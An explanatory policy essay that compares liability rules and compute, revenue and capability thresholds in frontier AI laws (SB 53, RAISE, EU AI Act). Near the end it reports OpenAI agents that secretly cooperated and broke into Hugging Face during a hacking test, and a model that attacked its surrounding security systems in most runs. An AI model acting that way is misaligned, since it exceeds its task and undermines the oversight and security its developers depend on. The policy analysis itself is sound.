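A company can't pay for more harm than its assets and insurance will cover. The economist Steven Shavell worked out what this does to a company's incentives in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay the damages a court might award. If it must pay for any harm it causes, it will choose its safety spending to minimize

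x + p(x) × min(h, w)

where x is what it spends on safety, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of spending, h is the harm, and w is what the company is worth. Once h exceeds w, further harm costs the company nothing.

Suppose an accident would do $100 million of damage, and a $300,000 safety system would cut the chance of it from 1 percent to 0.5 percent in a given year. The system would save

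everyone together: 0.005 × $100 million = $500,000

a company worth $200 million: 0.005 × $100 million = $500,000

a company worth $5 million: 0.005 × $5 million = $25,000

The system is worth its price to society and to the large company, but the small company would lose money by buying it, even if its owner understood the risk perfectly.

The legal rule matters too. Suppose a third company is worth $40 million. If it must pay for any accident, the system saves it only $200,000 and it won't buy it. If it must pay only when it was careless, buying the system removes an expected cost of

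0.01 × $40 million = $400,000

so it will buy the system. A negligence rule therefore gives some firms with limited assets a better incentive, but it doesn't help with the company worth $5 million, whose expected cost is only $50,000.

The model leaves out an owner's conscience, the risk to the owner's own life, and the fear of prison. It also leaves out regulators, who can require the safety system whatever the company is worth. Lawsuits work least well against small firms, which is a strong argument for applying safety rules to them. Compulsory insurance could help if insurers inspect sites and charge more for dangerous ones, but West Fertilizer's policy was far too small to cover the damage.

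Large companies can also be judgment-proof if the possible harm is big enough. Hausman makes this point about reactor owners, whose liability for a catastrophe is limited. A heavily indebted company may also take less care. Among the 306 chemical companies, each doubling of the ratio of debt to equity was associated with a 12 percent higher risk of injury. Kleindorfer and colleagues explain that creditors bear most of the risk at such companies but have no say in how much to spend on prevention. The result fits Shavell's theory, though a company short of cash might also cut safety spending because it can't afford it.

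If small firms can avoid paying for harm, large firms have a reason to give them the dangerous work. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins tested this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990) by comparing industries with different levels of worker exposure to hazardous substances. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20 percent between 1967 and 1980.

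That estimate could be wrong, because small firms can multiply in an industry for many reasons, such as new technology or a general move toward contracting out, and it is hard to control for all of them. The study also counted companies, not accidents, so it doesn't show that the work became more dangerous when it moved. It concerned long-term harms such as cancer, where a small firm may have dissolved by the time its workers fall ill. The incentive to move work to small firms may be weaker when the risk is a sudden explosion, because the victims can sue at once and the larger company may lose a supplier it needs.

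A hazard trigger limits what a company can gain this way. If a multinational moves its chlorine to a 12-person contractor, the contractor takes on the same duties under PSM and RMP. Under a firm-size trigger, the move could remove the duties as well as the liability, unless the law also counts the larger company that controls or pays for the work.

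## What triggers duties in frontier AI laws

California and New York combine a hazard trigger with a firm-size trigger. A developer owes some duties once the computing power it uses to train a model passes a threshold, and owes the heavier ones only if it also has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act has a computing threshold but no minimum revenue.

### Training compute

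Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A common estimate for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens would take about

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

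which is slightly above the 10^26 threshold in California and New York. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count in the estimate.

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), adds the compute used in later training to that of the original run. A developer that uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP on the first run and 4 × 10^25 on further training is therefore over the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The law also covers a developer that has started training and intends to use enough compute to exceed the threshold, so a company can usually tell in advance whether the law will apply.

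Duties are less clear when one company modifies another's model. *More on SB 53*, a post in the newsletter Out of Control written before the bill passed, interprets it as placing no duties on a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model. A reader replied that the definition of a frontier model includes the compute from the original training run. The post's interpretation seems better, because the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use. However, no court seems to have settled the point.

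### What SB 53 requires of large and small developers

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A large frontier developer is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | None required | Publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year |
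| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions | Summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No regular report | Send the state a summary of any assessment, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | No extra duty |
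| False or misleading statements | Banned if they concern catastrophic risk | Also banned if they concern compliance with the framework |
| Safety staff who report dangers | No retaliation, and notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel |
| Civil penalty under SB 53's transparency rules | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

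SB 53 comes closest to measuring danger directly in its framework requirement. The framework must describe the capability thresholds that the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and what the developer does to reduce that risk. The developer sets these thresholds itself. A frontier developer with less revenue doesn't have to set any, so it could release a model under SB 53 without testing it for dangerous abilities.

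The revenue test also weakens enforcement. If a developer with $300 million in revenue conceals a serious incident, it breaks the law, but the attorney general can't seek SB 53's civil penalty. The rider on OSHA's budget limits enforcement against small employers in a similar way. Employees can still sue a frontier developer of any size for retaliation, and another state law might provide a penalty.

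Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, a fast-growing company counts as large only after a delay. A developer that earned $400 million in 2026 and $2 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, although it could have released several frontier models by then. As with the FDA's fee waiver, counting affiliates stops a multinational from using a subsidiary to qualify as small, but a start-up can still qualify after taking billions of dollars from an investor that doesn't control it.

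### How the revenue test entered the bill

California's first attempt, SB 1047 in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train. The cost threshold applied to the model, so a start-up with no revenue would have been covered if it had spent enough. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, arguing in part that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous as expensive ones. He then asked a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to propose a better approach.

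SB 53 had a compute threshold but no revenue test when it reached its July 2025 hearing in the California Assembly. *SB 53* (2025), the analysis that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection prepared for that hearing, describes an amendment that would limit the bill to developers with more than $100 million in revenue, so as not to overburden smaller start-ups. The figure came from a transparency proposal that the AI company Anthropic had published nine days earlier.

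The committee presented the amendment as a response to the Working Group's finding that compute alone was an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate. But the Working Group had suggested using compute as an inexpensive first filter to find developers that might need closer scrutiny. A revenue test removes some of those developers from the group without anyone looking at their models.

The same amendments also removed a proposed finding that 10^26 FLOP captured "only highly resourced developers spending hundreds of millions of dollars". If that finding was right, the compute threshold already excluded nearly every firm that was small in the ordinary sense, and the revenue test mainly helped well-funded companies with little revenue.

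By September the threshold had risen to $500 million. According to the same committee's later analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), this was one of several changes meant to address opponents' concerns. Others removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The bill also gained its lower level of duties, so the changes did not help every low-revenue developer:

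| Revenue of a developer above 10^26 FLOP | July amendments | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | No duties | Basic duties |
| $300 million | Full duties | Basic duties |
| $800 million | Full duties | Full duties |

California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year to the definitions that set the law's thresholds, starting by January 1, 2027, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general change the definition by regulation. Under the final law, only the legislature can change it, which gives developers more certainty but makes mistakes slower to correct.

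### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used the same two tests as SB 1047: more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that lawmakers replaced these tests with California's definitions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

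The amended text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, divides most duties between large and small developers in the same way as SB 53. But it gives frontier developers of any size 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so.

New York requires more of large developers. They can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement that names their main owners, and they must renew it at least every two years. Large developers together pay the full cost of running the program, while smaller frontier developers pay nothing toward it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one.

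The act exempts New York's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI. This exemption depends on the activity and the type of institution, not on size.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, a kind of check that California dropped. An audit costs more than publishing a few facts about a model, so developers have more reason to care whether they fall above the threshold. The public also loses more protection when a dangerous model is exempt.

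### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. These duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue. A company with 30 employees that trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP would owe them in Europe but would owe none under SB 53 or RAISE.

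A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold can try to show that the model doesn't pose systemic risk, much as an NRC applicant can show that it doesn't need an emergency plan. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The Working Group, quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists the other criteria the Commission can use, including test results, training cost, and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses use the model. The number of users measures reach more directly than revenue does.

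The EU's AI Act gives small firms some relief, but much of it is for those that make high-risk products, such as software for screening job applicants. These firms can use simpler technical documents, for example. For many breaches, the Act caps fines at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide turnover. The cap is the higher of the two for most companies and the lower for small and medium-sized ones.

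As adopted in 2024, the Act put the fines for general-purpose models in a separate article without that concession. The maximum there is €15 million or 3 percent of turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with €20 million in turnover,

3 percent of turnover: 0.03 × €20 million = €0.6 million

so the maximum is €15 million, or 75 percent of its annual turnover. The small-firm rule would have capped the fine at €0.6 million. The Commission must still keep any fine proportionate, so a small company would be unlikely to pay the maximum for a minor breach.

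The main differences are:

| | SB 53 | RAISE | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Revenue needed for the heaviest duties | More than $500 million | More than $500 million | None |
| Can the regulator cover a model below the compute threshold? | No | No | Yes |

### Could federal law replace the state thresholds?

SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it. Both SB 53 and RAISE let the state accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if the federal rule is at least as strict in substance.

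In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so pre-emption would need an act of Congress or a successful argument in court. Congress does not seem to have passed such an act by October 2026, and the state thresholds still stand. A federal law could keep, change or drop the revenue test, and that choice would apply to developers in every state.

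### The case for a revenue test

The legislature's stated reason was to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier" (a finding that SB 53 kept from earlier drafts). Much of the cost of a safety framework is fixed, because a company needs people to write it, run the tests and keep records however many customers it has. If this work cost $5 million a year, it would take 10 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 million, but 0.1 percent for one that earns $5 billion.

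*Out of Control* criticizes the test but says that if only established companies can afford to comply, the law protects them from new rivals. An exemption might encourage more companies to attempt very large training runs.

Revenue may be the wrong denominator, though. A company that can spend $200 million on training can probably afford a $5 million safety program:

$5 million / $200 million = 2.5 percent

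The fixed-cost argument is much stronger for a ten-person firm that adapts someone else's model, but such a firm normally falls below the compute threshold.

Anthropic supported SB 53 and argued that smaller companies were less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. This too is a better argument for a compute threshold than for a revenue test. A company that has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP can no longer be considered unlikely to develop a powerful model, whatever it earns. Anthropic was large enough to be covered, so it wasn't asking for an exemption for itself. But it said the bill would formalize practices it already followed, so its compliance costs would be lower than those of a company without such practices.

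Simplicity is a better reason for using revenue. A company knows last year's revenue before it begins a training run, and its accountants already calculate it. Under the AGORA text, California's Department of Technology is to favor definitions that a developer can apply early, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. Revenue meets the first two criteria well, but it is harder for outsiders to verify because many AI start-ups are private and don't publish their accounts.

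Supporters can also argue that the largest companies have the most users, so their mistakes reach the most people. This is often true of a paid chatbot but much less true of a model that a company gives away. The number of users matters little if the danger is that one person uses the model to make a weapon.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than individual models. They argue that much of the risk comes from how a company works: how it protects its models from theft, how it uses them internally before release, and who can overrule its safety staff. A rule that applies to one model at a time can miss these things, and can become outdated when developers find ways to make models more capable without a larger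 training run.

Many of SB 53's duties already concern the company as a whole, although compute determines which companies the law covers. A large developer's framework, for example, must address the developer's security, its internal governance and the risks from its own use of its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a frontier AI law could be triggered by a company's spending on AI research and development instead of its revenue. A threshold of $1 billion a year would cover a start-up that spends $2 billion on AI research and has $50 million in revenue, but not a supermarket chain that spends $20 million and has $50 billion in revenue.

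California's stated aim in SB 53 is for the definition of a large developer to capture "well-resourced" ones. A test based on AI research spending fits that aim better than a revenue test, because a company can be well-resourced before it has much revenue. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before it had released a product. But a spending test would be harder to apply, since companies could disagree about what counts as AI research, and it would still miss a company that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model.

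### Objections to the small-developer exemption

The main objection to revenue thresholds is that a model's danger doesn't depend on its developer's revenue. *Out of Control* argues that a 10^26-FLOP model is no safer because a lean start-up trained it. If a company earning $600 million and one earning $60 million train equally capable models, only the first has to explain how it tests for catastrophic risks.

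This is a strong objection to a law about catastrophic risk, and evidence from other industries gives no clear reason to expect smaller firms to be safer. But the newsletter's view is that the risks are small and that SB 53 isn't worth its cost for companies of any size. Someone who agrees could remove the inconsistency by repealing the duties for large developers instead of extending them to small ones.

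The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups similarly argued that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size", in a joint letter reprinted in the committee's September analysis. Their members include some of the largest technology companies, which would benefit if their smaller rivals had the same duties. The three groups also described the bill as if it applied only to companies above $500 million, and the committee noted that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest amendments.

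The letter has better support in the Working Group's report, which it quotes. The Working Group cautioned against customary company-level thresholds because small organizations can build influential and potentially risky models. Its example was the Chinese company DeepSeek. That example is awkward for a compute threshold too. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model used 37 billion parameters for each token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so training took about

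6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a thirtieth of California's threshold. Dropping the revenue test would not have brought V3 under SB 53.

The Working Group also warned that company-level thresholds could cover large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI. According to the newsletter Out of Control, about 9,100 American companies had sales above $500 million in 2024, including banks, hospital systems and retailers. But the newsletter expects nearly all of them to license models instead of training their own, which wouldn't make them frontier developers.

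It also objects that the threshold could distort how companies grow, and compares it to French labor rules that start at 50 employees. A French firm can avoid those rules by staying at 49, but a developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training needs revenue to repay its investors, and probably wouldn't turn customers away to avoid writing a safety framework. Outsourcing is a more serious concern, because a large company could pay an independent start-up with revenue below the limit to train a model, and the start-up would have only the basic duties.

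Defenders of the exemption can reply that few companies have trained such a large model while earning so little, and that the basic duties still apply to them. A successful model may also raise its developer's revenue above $500 million within a year or two. But a model can do harm before it makes money, and a developer that releases its model for free may never earn that much. In SB 53, the legislature acknowledged part of this problem, stating that models from smaller companies may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that California may then need another law.

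## Which parts of the hazard-based design transfer to frontier AI

If California dropped its revenue test, training compute alone would decide which developers owed the law's heaviest duties. Compute would then have to indicate how hazardous a model is, as weight in pounds does for a stock of chlorine. Other parts of chemical, nuclear and drug law could also carry over to frontier AI, some more easily than the threshold.

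### Compute as a threshold quantity

A developer can estimate its training compute before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning the developer's secrets. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give these as two of the main reasons for basing a threshold on compute. They add that the threshold is hard to cheat, because a developer that cuts compute to stay under it will usually get a weaker model. Similarly, a plant that holds less chlorine limits how large a leak can be.

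The calculation is simple. One Nvidia A100 chip can do at most 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second, so in a week it can do

3.12 × 10^14 × 604,800 seconds = 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP

Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 20,000 chips running at full speed for six months. Newer chips are faster, but nobody does this much computing by accident, whereas a small plant can pass the ammonia threshold without its owner having heard of PSM.

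More compute also tends to produce more capable models, but Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They would use a compute threshold as a first filter, to decide which developers must notify the regulator and test their models. The test results would usually determine which safeguards a model needs. The computer scientist Sara Hooker was more skeptical, warning in 2024 that compute thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' limited role.

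The chlorine threshold triggers all of the Process Safety Management (PSM) requirements at once. A regulator can use compute to decide which developers to examine, but it is a poor basis for deciding what a developer must do.

### How compute's link to danger drifts

A pound of chlorine is as poisonous as it was when OSHA set its threshold in 1992. But 10^26 FLOP buys a more capable model every year, because developers keep finding better designs and training methods. If efficiency improves g times a year, then after t years the same ability takes

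10^26 / g^t FLOP

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute for the same ability after two years |
|---|---|
| 1.35 times | 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of 3 each year, a developer could match the original model two years later with a ninth of the compute, well below California's threshold. If it falls by a factor of 6 each year, the new model would also be below the EU's threshold.

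Estimates of the rate vary a good deal. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months:

central estimate: 2^(12/8) = 2.8 times a year

range: 2^(12/14) = 1.8 to 2^(12/5) = 5.3 times a year

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined results from 38 tests to put 179 models on a single scale of ability. Its estimates of the efficiency gain were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

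*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that there may be no single rate of efficiency gain. An earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, but the paper's results for very small models, at 10^16 FLOP, suggest it could be only 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year. The paper also traces most of the gain at larger scales to two changes, a new model design called the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of data. Efficiency may therefore jump when someone has a good idea, so a law that lowered its threshold by a fixed percentage each year could easily set it at the wrong level.

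It isn't obvious that the threshold should fall. The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so a model trained with a fixed amount of compute soon falls far behind the leaders. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying that it could burden smaller developers and was about a hundredth of what leading models use (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)).

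Whether it matters that a model lags behind the leading ones depends on the type of danger. An old model may become less dangerous for hacking as defenders use newer models to fix their software. Someone who uses an old model to make a virus doesn't face the same obstacle, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities the way they fix software. A threshold for hacking might therefore reasonably rise over time while one for biological weapons fell.

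### Distillation, computing at use, and open weights

A compute threshold can miss a capable model made by distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Suppose one company trains a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and a rival uses that model's answers to train another with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The rival's training compute would be a fifth of California's threshold, but its model might have much of the first model's ability. PSM's exception for weak ammonia solutions doesn't have this problem, because diluting ammonia makes it safer.

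Nobody seems to know how much ability developers gain from distillation. In July 2026 American officials accused Chinese companies, including the maker of the model Kimi K3, of distilling American models. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* notes that it isn't clear how much of Kimi's advanced ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ideas.

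Training compute also leaves out the computing that a model does when someone uses it. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of finding a working attack on each try. If the tries are independent, a user who can afford 100 of them has a much better chance:

1 − 0.98^100 = 87 percent

The model and its training compute are the same in both cases, so a compute threshold can't distinguish them. Kleindorfer and colleagues' hazard score for chemical plants had a similar weakness because it left out temperature and pressure.

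Open-weight models, which anyone can download, limit what duties on the leading companies can achieve. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months on average. If the gap is still that short, safeguards on a closed model only delay the public's access to similar capabilities by a few months, unless the law also covers the open model. But the open model may fall below the compute threshold if its developer used distillation and more efficient training.

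### Capability thresholds as hazard classes

A capability threshold classifies a model by what it can do, so it is more like the list of select agents than a chemical threshold set in pounds.

In September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), if it can do either of two things without a person guiding it:

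- find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended critical systems
- plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal

OpenAI tested Astra with automated tests and assessments by experts. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws, but OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the engine that runs code in Chrome. While taking that test, Astra found and used two more flaws that nobody had reported. In the experts' assessments, it also broke out of a web browser's protections and gained full control of an operating system.

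These results describe danger much more directly than a count of operations, but they came late. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out the Critical level. The company did not decide until September 1, when the model had already existed for weeks. A chemical company can read the quantity on a delivery note before it fills a tank, but a developer can't test a model before training it, so some duties have to begin on the basis of compute or another forecast.

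Biological risks are harder to classify. Anthropic classifies a model as CB-1 if it can help with known chemical or biological weapons, and as CB-2 if it can help with new ones. In June 2026 it placed Mythos 5 at CB-1 but not CB-2, calling this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" (Anthropic). It later gave Claude Opus 5 the same classification (Anthropic).

Nobody can safely test for CB-2 by asking a team to build a new weapon, so the evidence is indirect. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's decision on the later Mythos 5.1, emphasizes how much that decision depended on labor-intensive evaluations. Such tests are slow, expensive and hard for others to repeat.

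### Who sets the threshold and who runs the test

OpenAI wrote the definition of "Critical", tested its own model, and decided that its safeguards were good enough for release. Anthropic did much the same for its levels. A chemical company can't do this, because OSHA and EPA set the thresholds and can fine the company for ignoring them.

Self-grading has not always favored the developer. OpenAI gave Astra its most serious cyber rating and delayed parts of its development and release. But developers can also change the thresholds they set for themselves. By May 2026 Anthropic had reworded CB-2, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The old text was about helping expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The new text requires that a model could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic called this a clarification,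 but it reads like a higher bar, though that doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have crossed the old one.

OSHA has raised a threshold too, doubling the one for ammonia. But OSHA made that decision itself after taking public comments on its proposal, rather than leaving it to the companies that store ammonia.

An official definition would be harder for a developer to alter, but it could be slow to update. Removing *Brucella* from the list of select agents took almost five years, and an AI model's abilities can be out of date in months. Companies and outsiders also can't check a government standard unless it is public. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models in August 2026 but declined to publish it.

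A law could have an agency define the classes of danger and independent testers decide which models belong in each. Experts advising California proposed something similar in November 2026. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state would set baseline standards, and licensed organizations would turn them into tests and give regulators the full results. The proposals have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them.

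Independent testers may still want to please the companies that hire them. A staff member at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Experts therefore suggested that state officials consider taking on the job of assigning evaluations to auditors (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

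### Adding up linked training runs

PSM treats connected tanks as one process. A similar rule works for training runs that build on each other. Suppose a developer uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for a first run, 3 × 10^25 for later training, and 2 × 10^25 to generate practice data with another model:

first run and later training: 6 × 10^25 + 3 × 10^25 = 9 × 10^25 FLOP

with the practice data: 9 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 = 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP

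California's definition mentions later training but not data generation, so this model would probably be just below its threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, the total should include both. Lawfare lists the definition of a frontier model among the ambiguities in California's law that officials should resolve.

Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the first large training run. They argue that later training usually uses about 1 percent as much compute, that the research linking compute to ability covers only the first run, and that recalculating the total after every small change would be impractical. The 1 percent figure looks outdated. In August 2026 OpenAI was holding back a large run of reinforcement learning, a kind of later training, as a risk in its own right. Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that improvements after the first run can raise ability as much as a 5-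 to 20-fold increase in training compute would, so a developer could gain that much ability while adding very little to its compute total.

The sum-of-fractions rule transfers less well. Two models trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each don't combine into one trained with 1.2 × 10^26. Adding 60 percent of a hacking threshold to 60 percent of a biological one wouldn't mean much either, because the tests don't measure additive quantities.

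The test for whether tanks count together might be more useful for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. PSM counts tanks together when one accident could involve them all. A regulator could likewise assess many copies of a model as one system if they can send each other messages, because together they may be able to do things that no single copy could.

### Tiers

Tiering carries over well because it requires less confidence in any single number. A lower tier might begin at 10^25 FLOP with light duties, such as notifying the regulator and running basic tests. Heavier duties would begin when a model crossed a capability threshold, whatever its compute. This would partly answer Sacks's objection, because a small developer above 10^25 FLOP would have only the light duties unless tests showed that its model had dangerous capabilities.

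EPA's Program 1, for plants whose worst release wouldn't reach the public, suggests that a developer could leave the higher tier by showing that its model lacks the dangerous ability. The comparison is imperfect because a chemical cloud disperses with distance but a model can cause harm anywhere.

The experts who advised California in 2025 also favored using several measures. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, their report suggested thresholds that officials could update as the technology changed, based on capability, level of risk, and effects such as the number of commercial users.

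### Securing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and anyone with a copy of them can run the model. The closest precedent is the regulation of select agents. Part 73 covers any living amount of a listed organism, and a law could similarly cover any copy of a model in a dangerous class. Anyone holding a copy would have to screen staff, restrict access and check who receives further copies.

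Some nuclear precautions would need to change. The weekly check on Category 2 sources, for example, wouldn't reveal this kind of theft, because a thief who copies weights leaves the original in place. A better precaution is to limit how fast data can leave the building. A model with 500 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits. Copying it would take

at 1 billion bits a second: 8,000 seconds, or 2.2 hours

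at 10 million bits a second: 800,000 seconds, or 9.3 days

The slower connection gives the company time to notice, much as strong barriers around a Tier 1 pathogen hold an intruder until guards arrive.

Developers already take some of these steps. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra include stricter isolation and encryption of saved copies, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the first training run of its next advanced model from November 2026 to January, partly to protect its weights better.

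Possession duties stop working once a developer publishes the weights, because a regulator that can inspect a few hundred laboratories can't register everyone who downloads a file. The law can do little about an open-weight model after the developer decides to publish it. The file also stays usable indefinitely, unlike a radioactive source, which eventually decays.

### Duties during training and internal use

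In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were taking an internal test of their hacking ability and had secretly cooperated beforehand (Hiscott and colleagues). A law that applied only when a developer released a model to the public would not have covered the danger, because OpenAI's own testing caused it.

Chemical and drug laws apply before anything is sold. OSHA's Process Safety Management (PSM) standard covers stored chlorine, and FDA's rules cover a drug's first trial. Regulating before a sale transfers well to frontier AI, and the incident is the best evidence that AI laws need to do it.

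OpenAI says, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. If so, the public was better protected from OpenAI's customers than from the company's own experiments. A developer usually has to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so testing for dangerous abilities is itself hazardous. A law could require strict isolation and monitoring during such tests, even if the model later turns out to be harmless.

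After the attack, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It also designed a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing their assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried this in 56 percent of runs without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test itself, for a failure it already knew about.

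Both leading American developers have since asked for rules on internal work. OpenAI wants California to require monitoring of frontier models during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones (InfoCom), compared with FDA's 30-day wait before a first drug trial. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait itself, which suggests that a voluntary rule would be weaker than the one Amodei wants Congress to pass.

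These duties are harder to enforce than a limit on chlorine, because an inspector can't observe a training run from outside the company. Amodei also proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, with the same access as employees, somewhat like the NRC's resident inspectors.

### Approval before release

An approval law would make a developer prove that its model is safe before releasing it, as a drug company must do for a new drug. *An FDA for AI?* (Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell, 2024) defines approval regulation as required experiments combined with a license that depends at least partly on the results.

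Carpenter and Ezell conclude that a simple copy of drug approval would fit AI badly. The product is hard to define when developers keep changing a model and other companies build on it. Regulators don't know all the kinds of harm to look for, and harm can spread beyond the person who uses the product. Carpenter and Ezell remain open to approval in the future because they think better tests and experience with other AI rules could solve some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favorable and argues that the government should seriously consider approval for frontier models after some preparation.

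The statistics are also less helpful than in drug trials. A trial measures how often a drug helps or harms patients like those who will take it. A test of an AI model's safeguards has to show that something almost never happens. If testers make 1,000 random attempts to get dangerous help and all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about

3/1,000 = 0.3 percent

at the usual 95 percent level of confidence. If people then made a million similar attempts, as many as 3,000 could succeed. Real attackers also choose their attempts carefully and share the ones that work, so the rate could be higher.

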